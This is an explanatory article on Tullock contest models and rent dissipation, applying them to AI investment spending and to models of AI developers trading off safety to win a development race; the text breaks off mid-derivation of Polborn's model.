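# Tullock contests, rent dissipation and the race for AI dominance

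## Tullock's contest model and how much rivals spend

In economics, a contest is a competition in which every rival pays its own costs, whether or not it wins the prize. Lobbying campaigns, lawsuits, patent races and wars are examples. The economist Gordon Tullock published the best-known model of contests in 1980, and economists have since used it to work out how much of a prize's value rivals will spend trying to win it. Some economists and AI safety researchers now apply this and related models to developers competing for dominance in artificial intelligence, to find out whether the developers overinvest and whether they cut safety to get ahead.

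### Rents and the cost of competing for them

The model grew out of an argument about monopoly. A monopolist earns a rent, which is a gain from a privileged position beyond what is needed to bring the resources into use. In the 1950s and early 1960s, economists who measured the harm from monopoly left this rent out. They counted only the deadweight loss, which is the value lost on sales that never happen because the price is too high, and treated the extra money that the remaining customers pay as a transfer rather than a cost. Tullock's *The Welfare Costs of Tariffs, Monopolies, and Theft*, first published in 1967, opens by noting that studies had repeatedly found very small costs "for practices that economists normally deplore".

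Tullock answered that firms spend money to get the rent, and that this spending is a real cost. Tullock (2003), in *The Origin Rent-Seeking Concept*, gives the example of a firm that can earn a monopoly profit of $100 by spending $99 to force out its competitors. Its books show a profit of $1, so anyone who looks only at profits concludes that monopoly hardly matters. Three journals rejected the 1967 article before the obscure *Western Economic Journal* accepted it. Anne Krueger arrived at essentially the same theory in 1974, apparently without having seen Tullock's article, and introduced the name "rent seeking". Her main case was import licences in countries such as India and Turkey. A licence let its holder buy at the low world price and sell at the higher domestic price, so firms would pay up to the rent they expected, for instance in bribes.

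Richard Posner, a law professor, turned the idea into arithmetic. Posner (1974), in *The Social Costs of Monopoly and Regulation*, compared monopoly with theft: stolen goods only change hands, but thieving and guarding against thieves both use up resources. He then assumed that becoming a monopolist is itself a competitive activity, so that the expected profit from trying is zero, and that the costs of trying are constant. On those assumptions the whole rent disappears into the pursuit of it. The effect on the estimates is large. Arnold Harberger had put the deadweight loss from monopoly in American manufacturing at no more than 0.1 per cent of national product; adding the rent brings the figure to about 3.4 per cent. (Posner distrusted the profit data behind both numbers.)

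Economists call this using up of a prize's value rent dissipation, and the dissipation rate is total spending divided by the prize. Posner assumed a rate of 100 per cent rather than deriving it from what individual rivals would choose to do. Hillman and Samet (1987), in *Dissipation of contestable rents by small numbers of contenders*, take seriously the objection that many contests for privilege are open only to a few insiders with the right connections. Without free entry, competition may not drive the profit to zero.

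### Tullock's 1980 contest

In "Efficient Rent Seeking" (1980) Tullock started from the rivals' own choices. There are n rivals and one prize, worth V to each of them. They choose their spending at the same time, and a rival that spends x wins with probability

xʳ ÷ (the sum of all the rivals' spending, each amount raised to the power r).

A rule like this, which turns efforts into chances of winning, is called a contest success function. The exponent r (some authors write R or alpha) is the contest's decisiveness, or how strongly a lead in effort raises the chance of winning. A rival that outspends its only opponent two to one wins half the time if r = 0, two-thirds if r = 1, four-fifths if r = 2 and eight-ninths if r = 3. Economists most often study the case r = 1, which is a raffle in which every dollar buys one ticket.

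*The theory of contests*, by Corchón, cites Stergios Skaperdas's proof that Tullock's formula follows from a handful of requirements. One is that measuring spending in cents instead of dollars does not change the odds. Another is that the odds between two rivals stay the same when a third drops out. Corchón finds this one debatable, because a team that withdraws from a sports league may have been the only one capable of beating the favourite.

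The usual way to predict spending is to look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no rival gains by changing only its own. The derivation is short:

1. Suppose that all rivals but one spend y. The remaining rival, if it spends x, expects to gain V·xʳ/(xʳ + (n − 1)yʳ) − x.
2. It keeps raising x until one more dollar adds exactly one dollar to the expected prize. Setting the derivative of the prize term equal to 1 gives V·r·xʳ⁻¹·(n − 1)yʳ/(xʳ + (n − 1)yʳ)² = 1.
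3. The rivals are identical, so try y = x. The powers of x nearly all cancel, leaving rV(n − 1)/(n²x) = 1.
4. Each rival therefore spends x = rV(n − 1)/n², and all n together spend rV(n − 1)/n. The dissipation rate is r(n − 1)/n.

With a prize of 100 and r = 1, two rivals spend 25 each, or 50 in all. Each wins half the time and expects a net gain of 25. Neither can do better by changing its spending alone. A rival that went up to 30 would win 54.5 per cent of the time and expect a net gain of 24.5, and one that went down to 20 would expect 24.4. If both spent nothing, each would expect 50, so competing costs them half the prize in total. As the number of rivals grows, each spends less but the total rises. Three rivals spend 22.2 each, or 66.7 in all, and ten spend 9 each, or 90 in all.

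Total spending on a prize of 100, by the formula:

| Decisiveness | 2 rivals | 3 rivals | 10 rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| r = 0.5 | 25 | 33.3 | 45 |
| r = 1 | 50 | 66.7 | 90 |
| r = 1.5 | 75 | 100 | 135 (not an equilibrium) |
| r = 2 | 100 | 133 (not an equilibrium) | 180 (not an equilibrium) |

In Tullock's 1980 model, the share of the prize that rivals spend competing for it depends on the number of rivals and on decisiveness, r. This share, the dissipation rate, reaches 100 per cent only in particular cases, such as two rivals with r = 2. The common belief that the model always predicts complete dissipation probably comes from confusing it with Tullock's 1967 article. Hillman and Ursprung (2016), in *Where are the Rent Seekers?*, trace the assumption of complete dissipation to that article as well as to Krueger and Posner.

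Free entry can lead rivals to spend the entire prize between them. If r = 1.5, newcomers keep joining until there are three rivals, when expected profit is zero and Posner's result holds exactly. If r = 1.25, the number is five. But Higgins, Shughart and Tollison point out in *Free entry and efficient rent seeking* that this zero-profit reasoning makes sense only when r lies between 1 and 2. At r = 1, each of n rivals still expects a profit of V/n², which shrinks as more join but never reaches zero. So a claim that a race will consume the entire prize needs an argument about how many rivals there are and how decisive a lead is.

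Timing can also raise or lower how much rivals spend. *Optimal Sequential Contests* (2018) finds that when rivals move one after another and later ones see what earlier ones spent, a few rivals are enough for almost full dissipation. When two rivals fight over a series of battles, *On Rent Dissipation in Dynamic Multi-battle Contests* (2026) proves that expected spending stays below the prize. The upper limit on that spending approaches 100 per cent of the prize as the minimum number of battles needed to decide the contest grows.

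### Spending more than the prize is worth

Rivals would not keep spending the amounts behind the table's entries above 100, because each would expect a loss and could avoid it by spending nothing. With two rivals, a prize of 100 and r = 3, the formula has each spend 75, for a total of 150. Each wins half the time, so its expected payoff is 50 − 75 = −25. Tullock gave a good deal of attention to overdissipation, the possibility that rivals together spend more than the prize is worth.

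The derivative in step 2 finds the best amount only among nearby amounts, and here a rival does better by spending nothing. In general, each rival's expected gain under the formula is V/n − rV(n − 1)/n², which is negative when r exceeds n/(n − 1). That threshold is 2 for two rivals, 1.5 for three and 1.11 for ten.

One rival dropping out is not an equilibrium either. If one spends nothing, the other needs only a token amount to win, and then the first has reason to come back in. Baye, Kovenock and De Vries (1994), in *The solution to the Tullock rent-seeking game when R > 2*, showed that the two-rival game nonetheless has an equilibrium in mixed strategies, in which each rival chooses at random among several amounts with set probabilities. In one of their examples, the prize is worth 3, r = 3, and rivals can spend only whole units. In equilibrium each spends 0 with probability 1/7, 1 with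 probability 3/7 and 2 with probability 3/7. Together they spend 18/7 on average, which is about 86 per cent of the prize.

Their proof that expected total spending can never exceed the prize starts from the fact that a rival can always spend nothing, so in equilibrium none expects a loss. The rivals' expected gains add up to the prize minus expected total spending, so that difference cannot be negative. The proof does not depend on Tullock's particular success function. Even within this limit, the waste can be very high. For two rivals with r above 2 and no limit on spending, Baye and colleagues find that total spending equals the prize on average.

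Rivals can still overspend in a single contest. In the small example, both spend 2 about 18 per cent of the time, for a total of 4 units on a prize worth 3. An observer who saw only that contest might wrongly call them irrational. Overspending on average requires different assumptions. In *Overconfidence in Tullock Contests*, Santos-Pinto and Sekeris (2025) let rivals overestimate how much their own effort affects the outcome, and overdissipation can then occur. Greater overconfidence always brings in more entrants, but it lowers effort when overconfidence is already high relative to the number of rivals.

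### The all-pay auction

As r grows without limit, the contest becomes an all-pay auction, in which the highest bid wins for certain, however small its lead, and everyone pays their bid. This is the natural model for a race where coming a close second is worth nothing.

No fixed pair of bids is stable here. If both rivals bid 60, either would gain by bidding 61. If one is ahead, the other would do better to bid zero, and then the leader has bid more than it needed to. Hillman and Samet show that two equal rivals competing for a prize of 100 each pick a bid at random from 0 to 100, with every amount equally likely. If one rival does this, a bid of 30 by the other wins 30 per cent of the time, so it returns 30 on average, which is exactly what it costs. The same is true of a bid of 80 or any other amount in the range. Since every bid yields an average profit of zero, neither rival can gain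 by choosing a particular bid instead of randomising.

Each rival spends 50 on average, so the expected total is 100. Adding rivals doesn't change that total, because each of n equal rivals bids V/n on average. Extreme decisiveness alone therefore produces Posner's full dissipation, without free entry. According to Hillman and Samet, spending falls below the value of the prize if taking part requires a minimum outlay or if rivals are risk-averse.

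Outcomes vary widely around that average. Two bids drawn evenly from 0 to 100 add up to more than 100 exactly half the time. Baye, Kovenock and De Vries calculated in *The incidence of overdissipation in rent-seeking contests* that this frequency falls only to 44 per cent as the number of rivals grows without limit.

If the prize is worth 100 to one rival and 50 to the other, the weaker rival will never bid above 50, so the stronger has no reason to either. In equilibrium, the stronger rival bids at random, with every amount between 0 and 50 equally likely, for an average of 25. The weaker rival stays out half the time and otherwise bids in the same way, averaging 12.5 overall. Expected total spending falls from 100 with equal rivals to 37.5. Hillman and Ursprung state the general rule that only the two rivals with the highest valuations compete, and their spending does not exceed the lower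 of those two valuations.

A clear leader therefore reduces waste, but the weaker rival still wins a quarter of the time. Because that rival values the prize at half as much, its wins add an expected loss of 12.5. If both rivals instead value the prize at 100 but the laggard's effort costs twice as much, the laggard makes the same bids and pays double for them, which raises total expected spending to 50. A clear leader also reduces spending in the raffle with r = 1, where valuations of 100 and 50 lead to total spending of 33.3, against 50 for equals.

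### Laboratory tests

The theory is hard to test in the field because governments that benefit from handing out rents have little reason to publish data on who competed for them. Hillman and Ursprung describe researchers using proxies instead, such as the number of upmarket restaurants and golf courses in capital cities. Tullock thought there was less rent seeking, at least in the United States, than the theory predicts. Most of the direct evidence on spending comes from experiments.

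Edward Millner and Michael Pratt ran the earliest test of Tullock's contest in 1989. They put subjects in pairs, changed the pairings from period to period and offered a prize of $8. With r = 1, the equilibrium is $2 each. Subjects spent $2.24 on average, a dissipation rate of 56 per cent against a predicted 50. With r = 3, Millner and Pratt took their prediction from the formula, which gives $6 each, or 150 per cent of the prize between them. Subjects spent an average of $3.34 each, for a dissipation rate of 84 per cent.

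That result is not evidence against the theory, because the formula does not apply at r = 3. Baye and colleagues calculated that the correct prediction is spending of about $3.90 each and a dissipation rate between 97.5 and 100 per cent. Subjects spent somewhat less than this, but the gap in the dissipation rate is not statistically significant after accounting for the rounding of payouts. The match is imperfect evidence for the theory, since subjects could add to their spending over a short interval, whereas in the model everyone chooses at once.

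Later experiments with r = 1 found much more overspending. *Overbidding and Heterogeneous Behavior in Contest Experiments* (Sheremeta, 2013) collected 30 studies, of which 28 reported spending significantly above the equilibrium. The median excess was 72 per cent, and the excess in those 28 studies ranged from 10 to 256 per cent. With a prize of 100, an excess of 72 per cent would mean that two rivals spend 86 in total instead of the predicted 50, and four rivals spend 129 instead of 75. In some of the studies, subjects lost money on average.

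Overspending rises with the number of rivals. In one experiment that Sheremeta describes, spending exceeded the equilibrium by 30 per cent with two players, 61 per cent with four and 230 per cent with nine, so the nine must together have spent nearly three times the prize. Part of the explanation is error. Sheremeta had groups of four compete for a prize of 120, where the equilibrium is 22.5 each, and varied only the subjects' budgets. Those with 60 spent 29.3 on average and those with 40 spent 21.0, about what one would expect if many were choosing partly at random. Some people also like to win. When he offered a prize of zero, more than 40 per cent of subjects paid to compete for it, and they tended to be the ones who had spent most when the prize had value.

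It is uncertain how far these figures apply to other settings. Chowdhury and Marini (2023), in *Overbidding and Heterogeneous Behavior in Contest Experiments*, re-examined the same 30 studies and found significantly more overspending in one-shot games than in repeated ones. This suggests that experience reduces overspending and that it may be worst in contests people enter only once. Their data come from five Western countries, and they could not weight the studies by size. Overspending is also less general than the raffle experiments suggest. According to Chowdhury, Kovenock and Mukherjee (2024), in *Experimental Research on Contests*, it occurs in all-pay auctions with more than two players but not necessarily with two, and bids in these auctions cluster at the high and low ends instead of spreading evenly.

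The theory predicts the direction in which effort changes better than it predicts how much effort contestants make. Sheremeta (2018), in *Experimental Research on Contests*, reports that total effort rises with the size of the prize and the number of contestants, as predicted. Weaker players reduce their effort when they face a stronger one, and total effort falls as the gap between them widens, in both raffles and all-pay auctions.

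## How much of the spending on AI is wasted

A dissipation rate measures waste only when spending buys nothing except a better chance of winning, as with a bribe for an import licence. A data centre can also serve customers, whether or not its owner ends up ahead. Anyone who applies Tullock's model to AI therefore has to decide what the prize is, who competes for it, how decisive a lead is, and what the spending produces besides a better chance of winning. Depending on these choices, the same spending can be judged too high or too low.

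### Fitting the contest to AI

Naudé and Dimitri (2018), in *The Race for an Artificial General Intelligence*, assume the prize is artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI that can handle any kind of problem as well as a human can. They expect its inventor to earn winner-takes-all profits. *The AI investment race* (2026), a working paper from the Bank for International Settlements, instead models firms competing for a few dominant positions in a market.

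Total spending depends a good deal on the number of winning positions. If three equal rivals compete in Tullock's raffle, where r = 1, for a single prize of 100, they spend 66.7 in total. If the prize is split into two prizes of 50, drawn one after the other with no rival able to win both, they spend 41.7. An extra dollar of effort is worth less in the second case because a rival that loses the first draw still has a chance in the second.

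Naudé and Dimitri find that only the most competitive teams take part. They use an all-pay contest, but the logic is easier to see in the raffle. Two equal teams competing for $100 spend $50 between them. If a third team's dollar buys only a fraction *a* of a ticket, its first dollar raises its chance of winning by *a*/50, which is worth 2*a* dollars, so it enters only if *a* is above one half. The threshold rises to two-thirds against three equal incumbents and nine-tenths against ten. Naudé and Dimitri conclude that there will probably never be very many competing teams, because AGI is so difficult to build.

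They also consider an intermediate prize, a reward for a result that falls short of AGI. It gives teams a reason to invest even if AGI never arrives. More investment raises the quality of the eventual AGI, but it also raises the chance that somebody builds one, which in their view makes public control more urgent. Intermediate prizes were largely hypothetical in 2018, but AI developers now collect them by selling their models to businesses and consumers.

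Decisiveness is harder to settle. Kshirsagar and Chen (2026), in *The AI Infrastructure Revenue Gap*, argue that models are becoming a commodity and that market power will come from applications, where customers face switching costs. If so, a lead in building models is worth less than it seems. Their argument rests partly on model capabilities levelling off, which has not happened, but the point about switching costs doesn't depend on it. In any case, spending depends on how decisive firms expect a lead to be. By the basic formula, five equal rivals together spend 40 per cent of the prize if r = 0.5, 80 per cent if r = 1 and all of it if r = 1.25.

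### The BIS estimate

Five American companies do most of the investing. Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, collected their capital spending from company filings and forecasts, in billions of dollars:

| Company | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 (forecast) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 83 | 132 | 200 |
| Alphabet | 53 | 91 | 180 |
| Microsoft | 44 | 65 | 175 |
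| Meta | 39 | 72 | 135 |
| Oracle | 7 | 21 | 65 |
| Total | 226 | 381 | 755 |

The totals include warehouses, offices and ordinary cloud computing, and the five companies were already spending about $150 billion a year before the surge. Even so, the 2026 forecast equals about 2.4 per cent of American GDP, compared with roughly 1.5 per cent at the peak of the telecommunications boom of the late 1990s. Wachter and Wachter estimate that the total will reach about $1.09 trillion in 2027, although none of the five has issued formal guidance for that year.

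*The AI investment race* puts investment at around 1.5 times the efficient level on what it calls a conservative baseline, and around three times that level where demand is less elastic. Taken literally, these ratios mean that a third or two-thirds of the investment is excess, which would be about $250 billion or $500 billion of a $755 billion budget. The ratios describe a modelled boom rather than any one year, so the dollar figures indicate only the scale of the excess.

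As in Tullock's contest, part of what a firm gains by investing is market share that its rivals lose. The firm counts that part as a benefit, but the sector as a whole gains nothing from it. The working paper adds time and finance to this contest. Firms rush to commit early because a head start improves their position, and they borrow to do it. They also use circular financing, in which a chip maker or cloud company buys a stake in an AI lab and the lab commits to buying its chips or computing power. If revenue disappoints, indebted firms have to sell specialised hardware at low prices, because few others want it. Larger booms therefore end in deeper busts, and one firm's failure can spread to others through their financial ties. The BIS economists set the model's parameters from company accounts and disclosed deals.

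The elasticity of demand determines how much total revenue grows when firms add capacity. If customers buy much more when prices fall, new data centres enlarge the market. If they buy only a little more, the new capacity mostly pushes prices down, and a firm that builds it gains mainly at its rivals' expense.

A draft of the same work by Phurichai Rungcharoenkitkul supplied the contest model in the BIS's *Annual Economic Report 2026*, published in June. In the report, the sector's net surplus falls as competition pushes up capital spending, and it can turn negative in a scenario where AI's productivity is half the expected level and some of the financing unwinds. Surplus here means revenue minus capital spending and debt service, so it excludes what customers gain beyond the price they pay. The working paper describes its benchmark as the socially efficient level, but if that benchmark uses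 the same definition, 1.5 measures how far firms overinvest relative to what would be best for them collectively, and the figure for society as a whole could be different.

### Investment that is useful whoever wins

The case against calling this spending waste is that what it buys can be useful whoever wins the race. Computing capacity remains useful if its owner loses, and a new owner can run a bankrupt firm's data centre. Researchers who change employers take their knowledge with them, and rivals learn from published work and from each other's products. Overbuilding also benefits users by making AI services cheaper. The BIS cites the canal and railway manias as booms that drew in more capital than commercial returns could justify, but those returns exclude much of the benefit to people who used the canals and railways.

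Some of the spending is a transfer between companies rather than a use of resources. *AI and the global economy* (Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues, 2026) reports that strong demand has driven up the prices of AI-related goods, while the prices of other American exports stayed broadly flat or fell. When a cloud company pays more for the same chip, the extra money goes to the chip maker. Counting all of it as waste would be the opposite of the error Tullock found in the early monopoly studies, which treated every rent as a harmless transfer.

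Economists separate redistributive rent seeking, which only settles who gets an existing gain, from productive rent seeking, which also creates something. *Crowding-out in Productive and Redistributive Rent-Seeking* (Dari-Mattiacci, Langlais and colleagues, 2006) models strong rivals who face a minimum outlay and enter only some of the time. Occasionally nobody enters a productive contest and the prize is never created, a loss that can't occur in a redistributive contest. Because each rival is indifferent between entering and staying out, expected profits are zero, and the expected spending plus the expected loss from an empty contest equals the value of the prize. Several AI firms have already paid to enter, so an empty contest is unlikely, and duplication is a more plausible worry.

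Useful spending can still be excessive, however. Chung (1996), in *Rent-seeking contest when the prize increases with aggregate efforts*, changed Tullock's model so that every rival's effort enlarges the prize, including the losers' efforts. Even under this generous assumption, total effort is always above the efficient level when r = 1. Suppose rivals start at the efficient total, where one more dollar of effort adds one dollar to the prize. If one of them adds a dollar, the net surplus hardly changes, but that rival's chance of winning it goes up. Every rival has the same incentive, so together they spend more than the efficient total.

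A scaled-up version of Chung's example, with purely illustrative numbers, shows the size of the effect. Suppose AI firms invest z in total and earn 20√z in total, and each firm's share of earnings equals its share of investment.

1. Earnings minus investment are highest where one more unit of investment adds one unit of earnings, so 10/√z = 1 and z = 100. Firms then earn 200 and keep 100 after costs.
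2. A single rival that invests x expects 20x/√z − x. It raises x until 20/√z − 10x/z^1.5 = 1.
3. With n identical rivals, x = z/n, which gives z = (20 − 10/n)².

One firm alone would invest 100. Two rivals invest 225 for a combined net gain of 75, and three invest 278 for a net gain of 56. As the number of rivals grows, investment approaches 400 and the net gain disappears. With three rivals, investment is 2.8 times the efficient level of 100, but the extra 178 brings in 133 of extra earnings, so the waste is about 44.

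Decisiveness can even reverse the result. Chung shows that when r is low enough, rivals invest too little, because each bears the full cost of enlarging a prize that another will probably win. For three rivals in the same example:

| Decisiveness | Total investment | Total earnings | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| r = 0.25 | 44 | 133 | 89 |
| r = 0.5 | 100 | 200 | 100 |
| r = 1 | 278 | 333 | 56 |
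| r = 1.25 | 400 | 400 | 0 |

So far the example has counted only what the firms earn. Suppose society as a whole gains k times that amount. The efficient total investment is then 100k². If k = 1.67, this is 278, the same as three rivals invest when r = 1. They invest too much if k is lower and too little if it is higher.

A multiplier of that size can arise in an ordinary market. Suppose each unit of investment builds one unit of computing capacity, and capacity sells at a price of 20/√z, so that firms earn 20√z as before. Many buyers would have paid more than that price, and the capacity is worth 40√z to buyers in total, so k = 2 and the efficient total investment is 400. Three rivals investing 278 are then building too little, as firms with some market power usually do in textbook models. On the same square-root assumption, investing 1.5 times the level that is best for the firms as a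 group is justified once society gains 1.22 times what firms earn, and investing three times that level is justified once it gains 1.73 times. These thresholds apply to the BIS estimates only to the extent that their benchmark omits customers' gains. The less elastic case needs particular care, because the falling prices that make investment look excessive to the firms benefit their customers.

### Social and private returns to research

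Whether AI firms invest too much therefore depends on how far the benefits spill over to others. The best-known evidence on research and development in general comes from *Identifying Technology Spillovers and Product Market Rivalry*, by Nicholas Bloom, Mark Schankerman and John Van Reenen (2013). Research by one firm can help others that work on similar technology and hurt others that sell similar products. Bloom, Schankerman and Van Reenen separated the two effects by measuring how close American firms were to each other in the technologies they patented and in the markets they sold to. Using data from 1981 to 2001, they estimated a return of about 55 per cent to society as a whole and about 21 per cent to the firm doing the research.

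This is strong evidence against assuming that competitive research is wasteful. The private return includes business taken from rivals and the social return does not, so comparing the two already accounts for the harm that contest theory emphasises. A ratio of social to private return above one means that firms do too little research, and the estimated ratio is about 2.6.

That ratio may not hold for AI. It is an average over many industries, few of which were races for a handful of dominant positions. Most of the capital spending on AI goes on chips, buildings and power equipment. A company that rents out computing capacity charges its users for it, whereas others can use an idea without paying. Labs that train similar models at the same time also learn some of the same things separately. The ratio leaves out any risk of catastrophe that racing creates, because it was estimated from ordinary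 research.

For AI itself, the closest figures measure productivity rather than spillovers. Aldasoro and colleagues put the median estimate at about 0.5 percentage points of extra productivity growth a year, though estimates vary widely. In an economy of $31.5 trillion, roughly the size of America's, that would add about $160 billion to output in the first year and about $800 billion a year after five years. Gains on this scale could repay a great deal of investment, but they come from AI as a whole. Whether there is overinvestment depends on what the last few hundred billion dollars added, and less spending might have produced nearly the same gains.

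Wachter and Wachter instead infer the benefits from the spending. They assume that firms just break even on their marginal investment, and calculate that productivity in the AI sector must then rise about 2.7 times to justify the planned outlays. Their scenarios add between 5 and 58 percentage points to cumulative GDP growth by 2030. But if AI is a contest in which firms take earnings from each other, heavy investment is weaker evidence of large benefits than it would be in an ordinary market. In the example with three rivals, each firm breaks even on its last dollar of investment, but that dollar adds only 60 cents to the firms' combined earnings, and the other 40 cents comes from rivals.

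### Tullock's puzzle of low spending

*Dissipation in Rent-Seeking Contests with Entry Costs* (Cornes and Hartley, 2002) recounts Tullock's objection that complete dissipation can "explain too much", because in many real cases rivals appear to spend far less than the prize is worth. Someone who believes that the winner of the AI race will dominate the world economy could say the same of AI, since $755 billion a year looks modest against a prize of tens of trillions of dollars.

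Few or unequal rivals, low decisiveness and aversion to risk all hold spending down. In the raffle, two equal rivals spend a total of 50 per cent of the prize. That falls to 32 per cent if one rival gets four times as much out of each dollar as the other, and to 17 per cent if it gets ten times as much. AI firms also face limits on what they can finance. The BIS notes that the largest companies' spending commitments are outpacing their earnings and free cash flow, and some have begun to borrow. Spending held down by a shortage of funds could rise quickly if lenders became more willing to lend. According to Aldasoro and colleagues, the industry expects global AI investment to grow from about $500 billion to between $3 trillion and $4 trillion by 2030.

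Cornes and Hartley warn against taking a small number of rivals as proof of low waste, because something must be keeping the others out. If that is the cost of entry, it should be included in total spending. With a prize of 100, r = 1 and an entry cost of 4, five rivals enter, since a sixth would expect to lose money. They spend 80 competing and 20 on entry, so their total spending equals the prize. For AI, the entry cost would be what a developer must spend on staff, data and computing before it can compete with the leaders.

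The dissipation rate also cannot be calculated from the level of spending unless the value of the prize is known. By the basic formula, five equal rivals that spend $755 billion might be competing for a prize of $944 billion with r = 1, or for one of about $1.9 trillion with r = 0.5. The rate is 80 per cent in the first case and 40 per cent in the second. Waste can be large even when the rate is low. If $250 billion of a year's investment bought nothing of value to society, the loss would be $250 billion whether the prize was worth $1 trillion or $50 trillion.

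## How much safety rivals give up

Developers can also get ahead by skipping precautions. A lab that tests a new AI model for one week instead of six reaches the market sooner, and because the shorter test costs it no money, it doesn't appear in investment figures. Less testing raises the chance of an accident, and much of the harm would fall on other people. Economists and AI safety researchers have built models in which rivals give up safety to win. In most of these models, competition makes developers less careful than a single developer would be, but results differ on whether adding more rivals makes them even less careful.

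### Racing to the precipice

The best-known model comes from Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the precipice*, a report from Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute that became a journal article in 2016. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI:

1. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and µ, with every value equally likely.
2. Each team chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
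3. A team's score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first.
4. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.
5. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's success at 1 − e. Here e is enmity, or how bad a rival's success is for the team, from 0 (it doesn't mind who succeeds) to 1 (as bad as a disaster).

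The number µ sets how much skill matters compared with risk-taking. Dropping every precaution adds 1 to a team's score, so if µ = 1.5, the skill gap between the best and worst possible teams is one and a half times that gain.

Teams in this model compete by giving up safety rather than by spending money. The highest score wins outright, so the race is closer to an all-pay auction than to Tullock's raffle. Unlike a losing bidder in an all-pay auction, who still pays the bid, a losing team bears no loss from the safety it gave up, because it never builds its AI.

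How much safety teams give up depends on what they know. In the simplest case, no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the situation in AI research at the time, when organisations knew their own resources but not how hard AI would be to build. The equilibrium follows in four steps:

1. Suppose all n teams choose the same s. Each then wins with probability 1/n.
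2. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ. Winning is worth s to it and a rival's win is worth s(1 − e), a difference of se. The cut therefore gains it εse/µ.
3. The cut also adds ε to the risk of disaster in the cases where the team would have won anyway. That costs it ε/n.
4. Gain and cost balance when se/µ = 1/n, so s = µ/(en). If µ is at least en, teams choose complete safety.

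The probability of disaster is therefore 1 − µ/(en), or zero if µ is at least en. With two teams, µ = 1.5 and e = 1, each team chooses a safety level of 0.75 and the risk is 25 per cent. If both chose complete safety, a level of 1, each would win half the time and expect a payoff of 0.5. But a team that cut its level to 0.9 while its rival stayed at 1 would win 56 per cent of the time and expect 0.508. The rival has the same incentive, so the cuts continue until both are at 0.75. At that level each wins half the time and expects 0.375, and a team that alone cut a further 0.1 would expect 0.367.

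### What teams know about each other

If each team knows its own capability, x, but not its rivals', its equilibrium safety is x/(en − e + 1), up to a maximum of 1. With two teams and e = 1 this is x/2, so a team with a capability of 1.5 chooses 0.75 and a team with 0.4 chooses 0.2. Weak teams take bigger risks for two reasons. They win only when every rival is weaker, so the danger they accept seldom takes effect, and a small cut in safety raises their slim chance of winning by a large proportion. The probability of disaster is 1 − µn/((n + 1)(en − e + 1)) if µ is below en − e + 1, and (en − e + 1)ⁿ/((n + 1)µⁿ) otherwise.

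If every team knows every capability, only the gap Δ between the best two matters. If the leader chooses safety s, the runner-up can overtake it only by dropping to just below s − Δ, for an expected payoff of about s − Δ. If it lets the leader win, it expects s(1 − e). The runner-up stops competing when these payoffs are equal, at s = Δ/e, so the leader chooses that level (or complete safety, if Δ is larger than e). With e = 1 and a gap of 0.4, the leader's safety is 0.4. Two exactly equal teams give up all precautions and disaster is certain, much as equal bidders in an all-pay auction together spend the full value of the prize on average. Averaged over all possible gaps, the risk is 1 − µ/(e(n + 1)) when µ is below e. For higher µ, the term (µ − e)ⁿ⁺¹/(e(n + 1)µⁿ) is added.

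These formulas give the following probabilities of disaster for µ = 1.5:

| What each team knows | 2 teams, e = 1 | 5 teams, e = 1 | 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 5 teams, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No capabilities | 25% | 70% | 0% | 40% |
| Only its own | 50% | 75% | 33% | 58% |
| Everyone's | 52% | 75% | 30% | 54% |

Teams are safest in every column when they don't know their own capability, and Armstrong and colleagues find that this holds generally. Such a team has to pick one level of safety for all situations. A team that knows its own capability takes more risk when it is weak and doesn't make up for this when it is strong. With two teams and e = 1, the strongest possible team chooses a safety level of 0.75, the same as a team that doesn't know its capability, and every other team chooses less. When everyone's capability is known, the danger comes from close races. The average gap between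 the best two teams is µ/(n + 1), which falls from 0.5 with two teams to 0.25 with five.

More information and more teams usually mean more danger, but there are exceptions. When enmity and µ are both low, it is safer for teams to know everyone's capability than only their own, as in the two right-hand columns. When teams know only their own capability and µ is high, adding teams reduces the risk. With e = 0.5 and µ = 5, the risk is 3 per cent for two teams and 1.3 per cent for five, because only weak teams take risks and the best of five is rarely weak. Armstrong and colleagues still recommend encouraging teams to merge, since splitting them up would help only in very specific situations.

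Nobody can measure µ for real AI developers, so the percentages are illustrations. In the abstract of the 2016 article, Armstrong and colleagues say their advice depends on the results holding in more realistic models. The finding about ignorance also has limited practical use now that developers sell their models and publish test scores. Developers can still choose how much to reveal to each other, but in the table that choice changes the risk by less than four percentage points, and whether the risk rises or falls depends on enmity.

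Enmity matters much more. Halving it removes the risk for two ignorant teams. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), which builds on the same model, suggests that enmity between companies might be moderate because being first may not be an especially strong advantage, or because a disaster may threaten the wider economy that the firms care about.

### When the most reckless developer endangers everyone

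In *Racing to the precipice*, only the winner can cause a disaster. *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn 2025) drops that assumption and returns to Tullock's success function. Each of N developers chooses how loosely to restrict its technology. Looser restrictions make the product stronger, but if any developer crosses an unknown threshold of looseness, all of them suffer a catastrophe. The risk therefore depends only on the loosest restrictions chosen. If there is no catastrophe, the developers compete under Tullock's formula, with looseness in place of spending and a decisiveness of α. Winning is worth π, losing 0 and a catastrophe −1, so π is the value of the prize relative to the loss from catastrophe.

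Polborn's historical example is the atomic bomb. When the physicist Arthur Compton heard in 1942 that a nuclear explosion might set off the atmosphere or the ocean, he felt it would be better to lose to the Nazis than run any such risk, a position that corresponds to π = 0. He later decided to go ahead as long as the chance of this was below about three in a million.

In any equilibrium without randomising, all developers choose the same looseness, even if some care much more about winning than others. A developer that is stricter than its loosest rival can relax to that rival's level and improve its odds without adding any risk. The developer keenest to win therefore sets the level for everybody. To see when it will hold back, suppose all N are at the same level and it considers loosening by 1 per cent:

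1. Its chance of winning rises by α(N − 1)/N² percentage points, and each point is worth π.
2. The chance that everyone survives falls by ε per cent. Polborn calls ε the survival elasticity. A catastrophe would cost the developer 1 plus the prize it could expect, π/N.
3. It holds back only if απ(N − 1)/N² is no greater than ε(1 + π/N).

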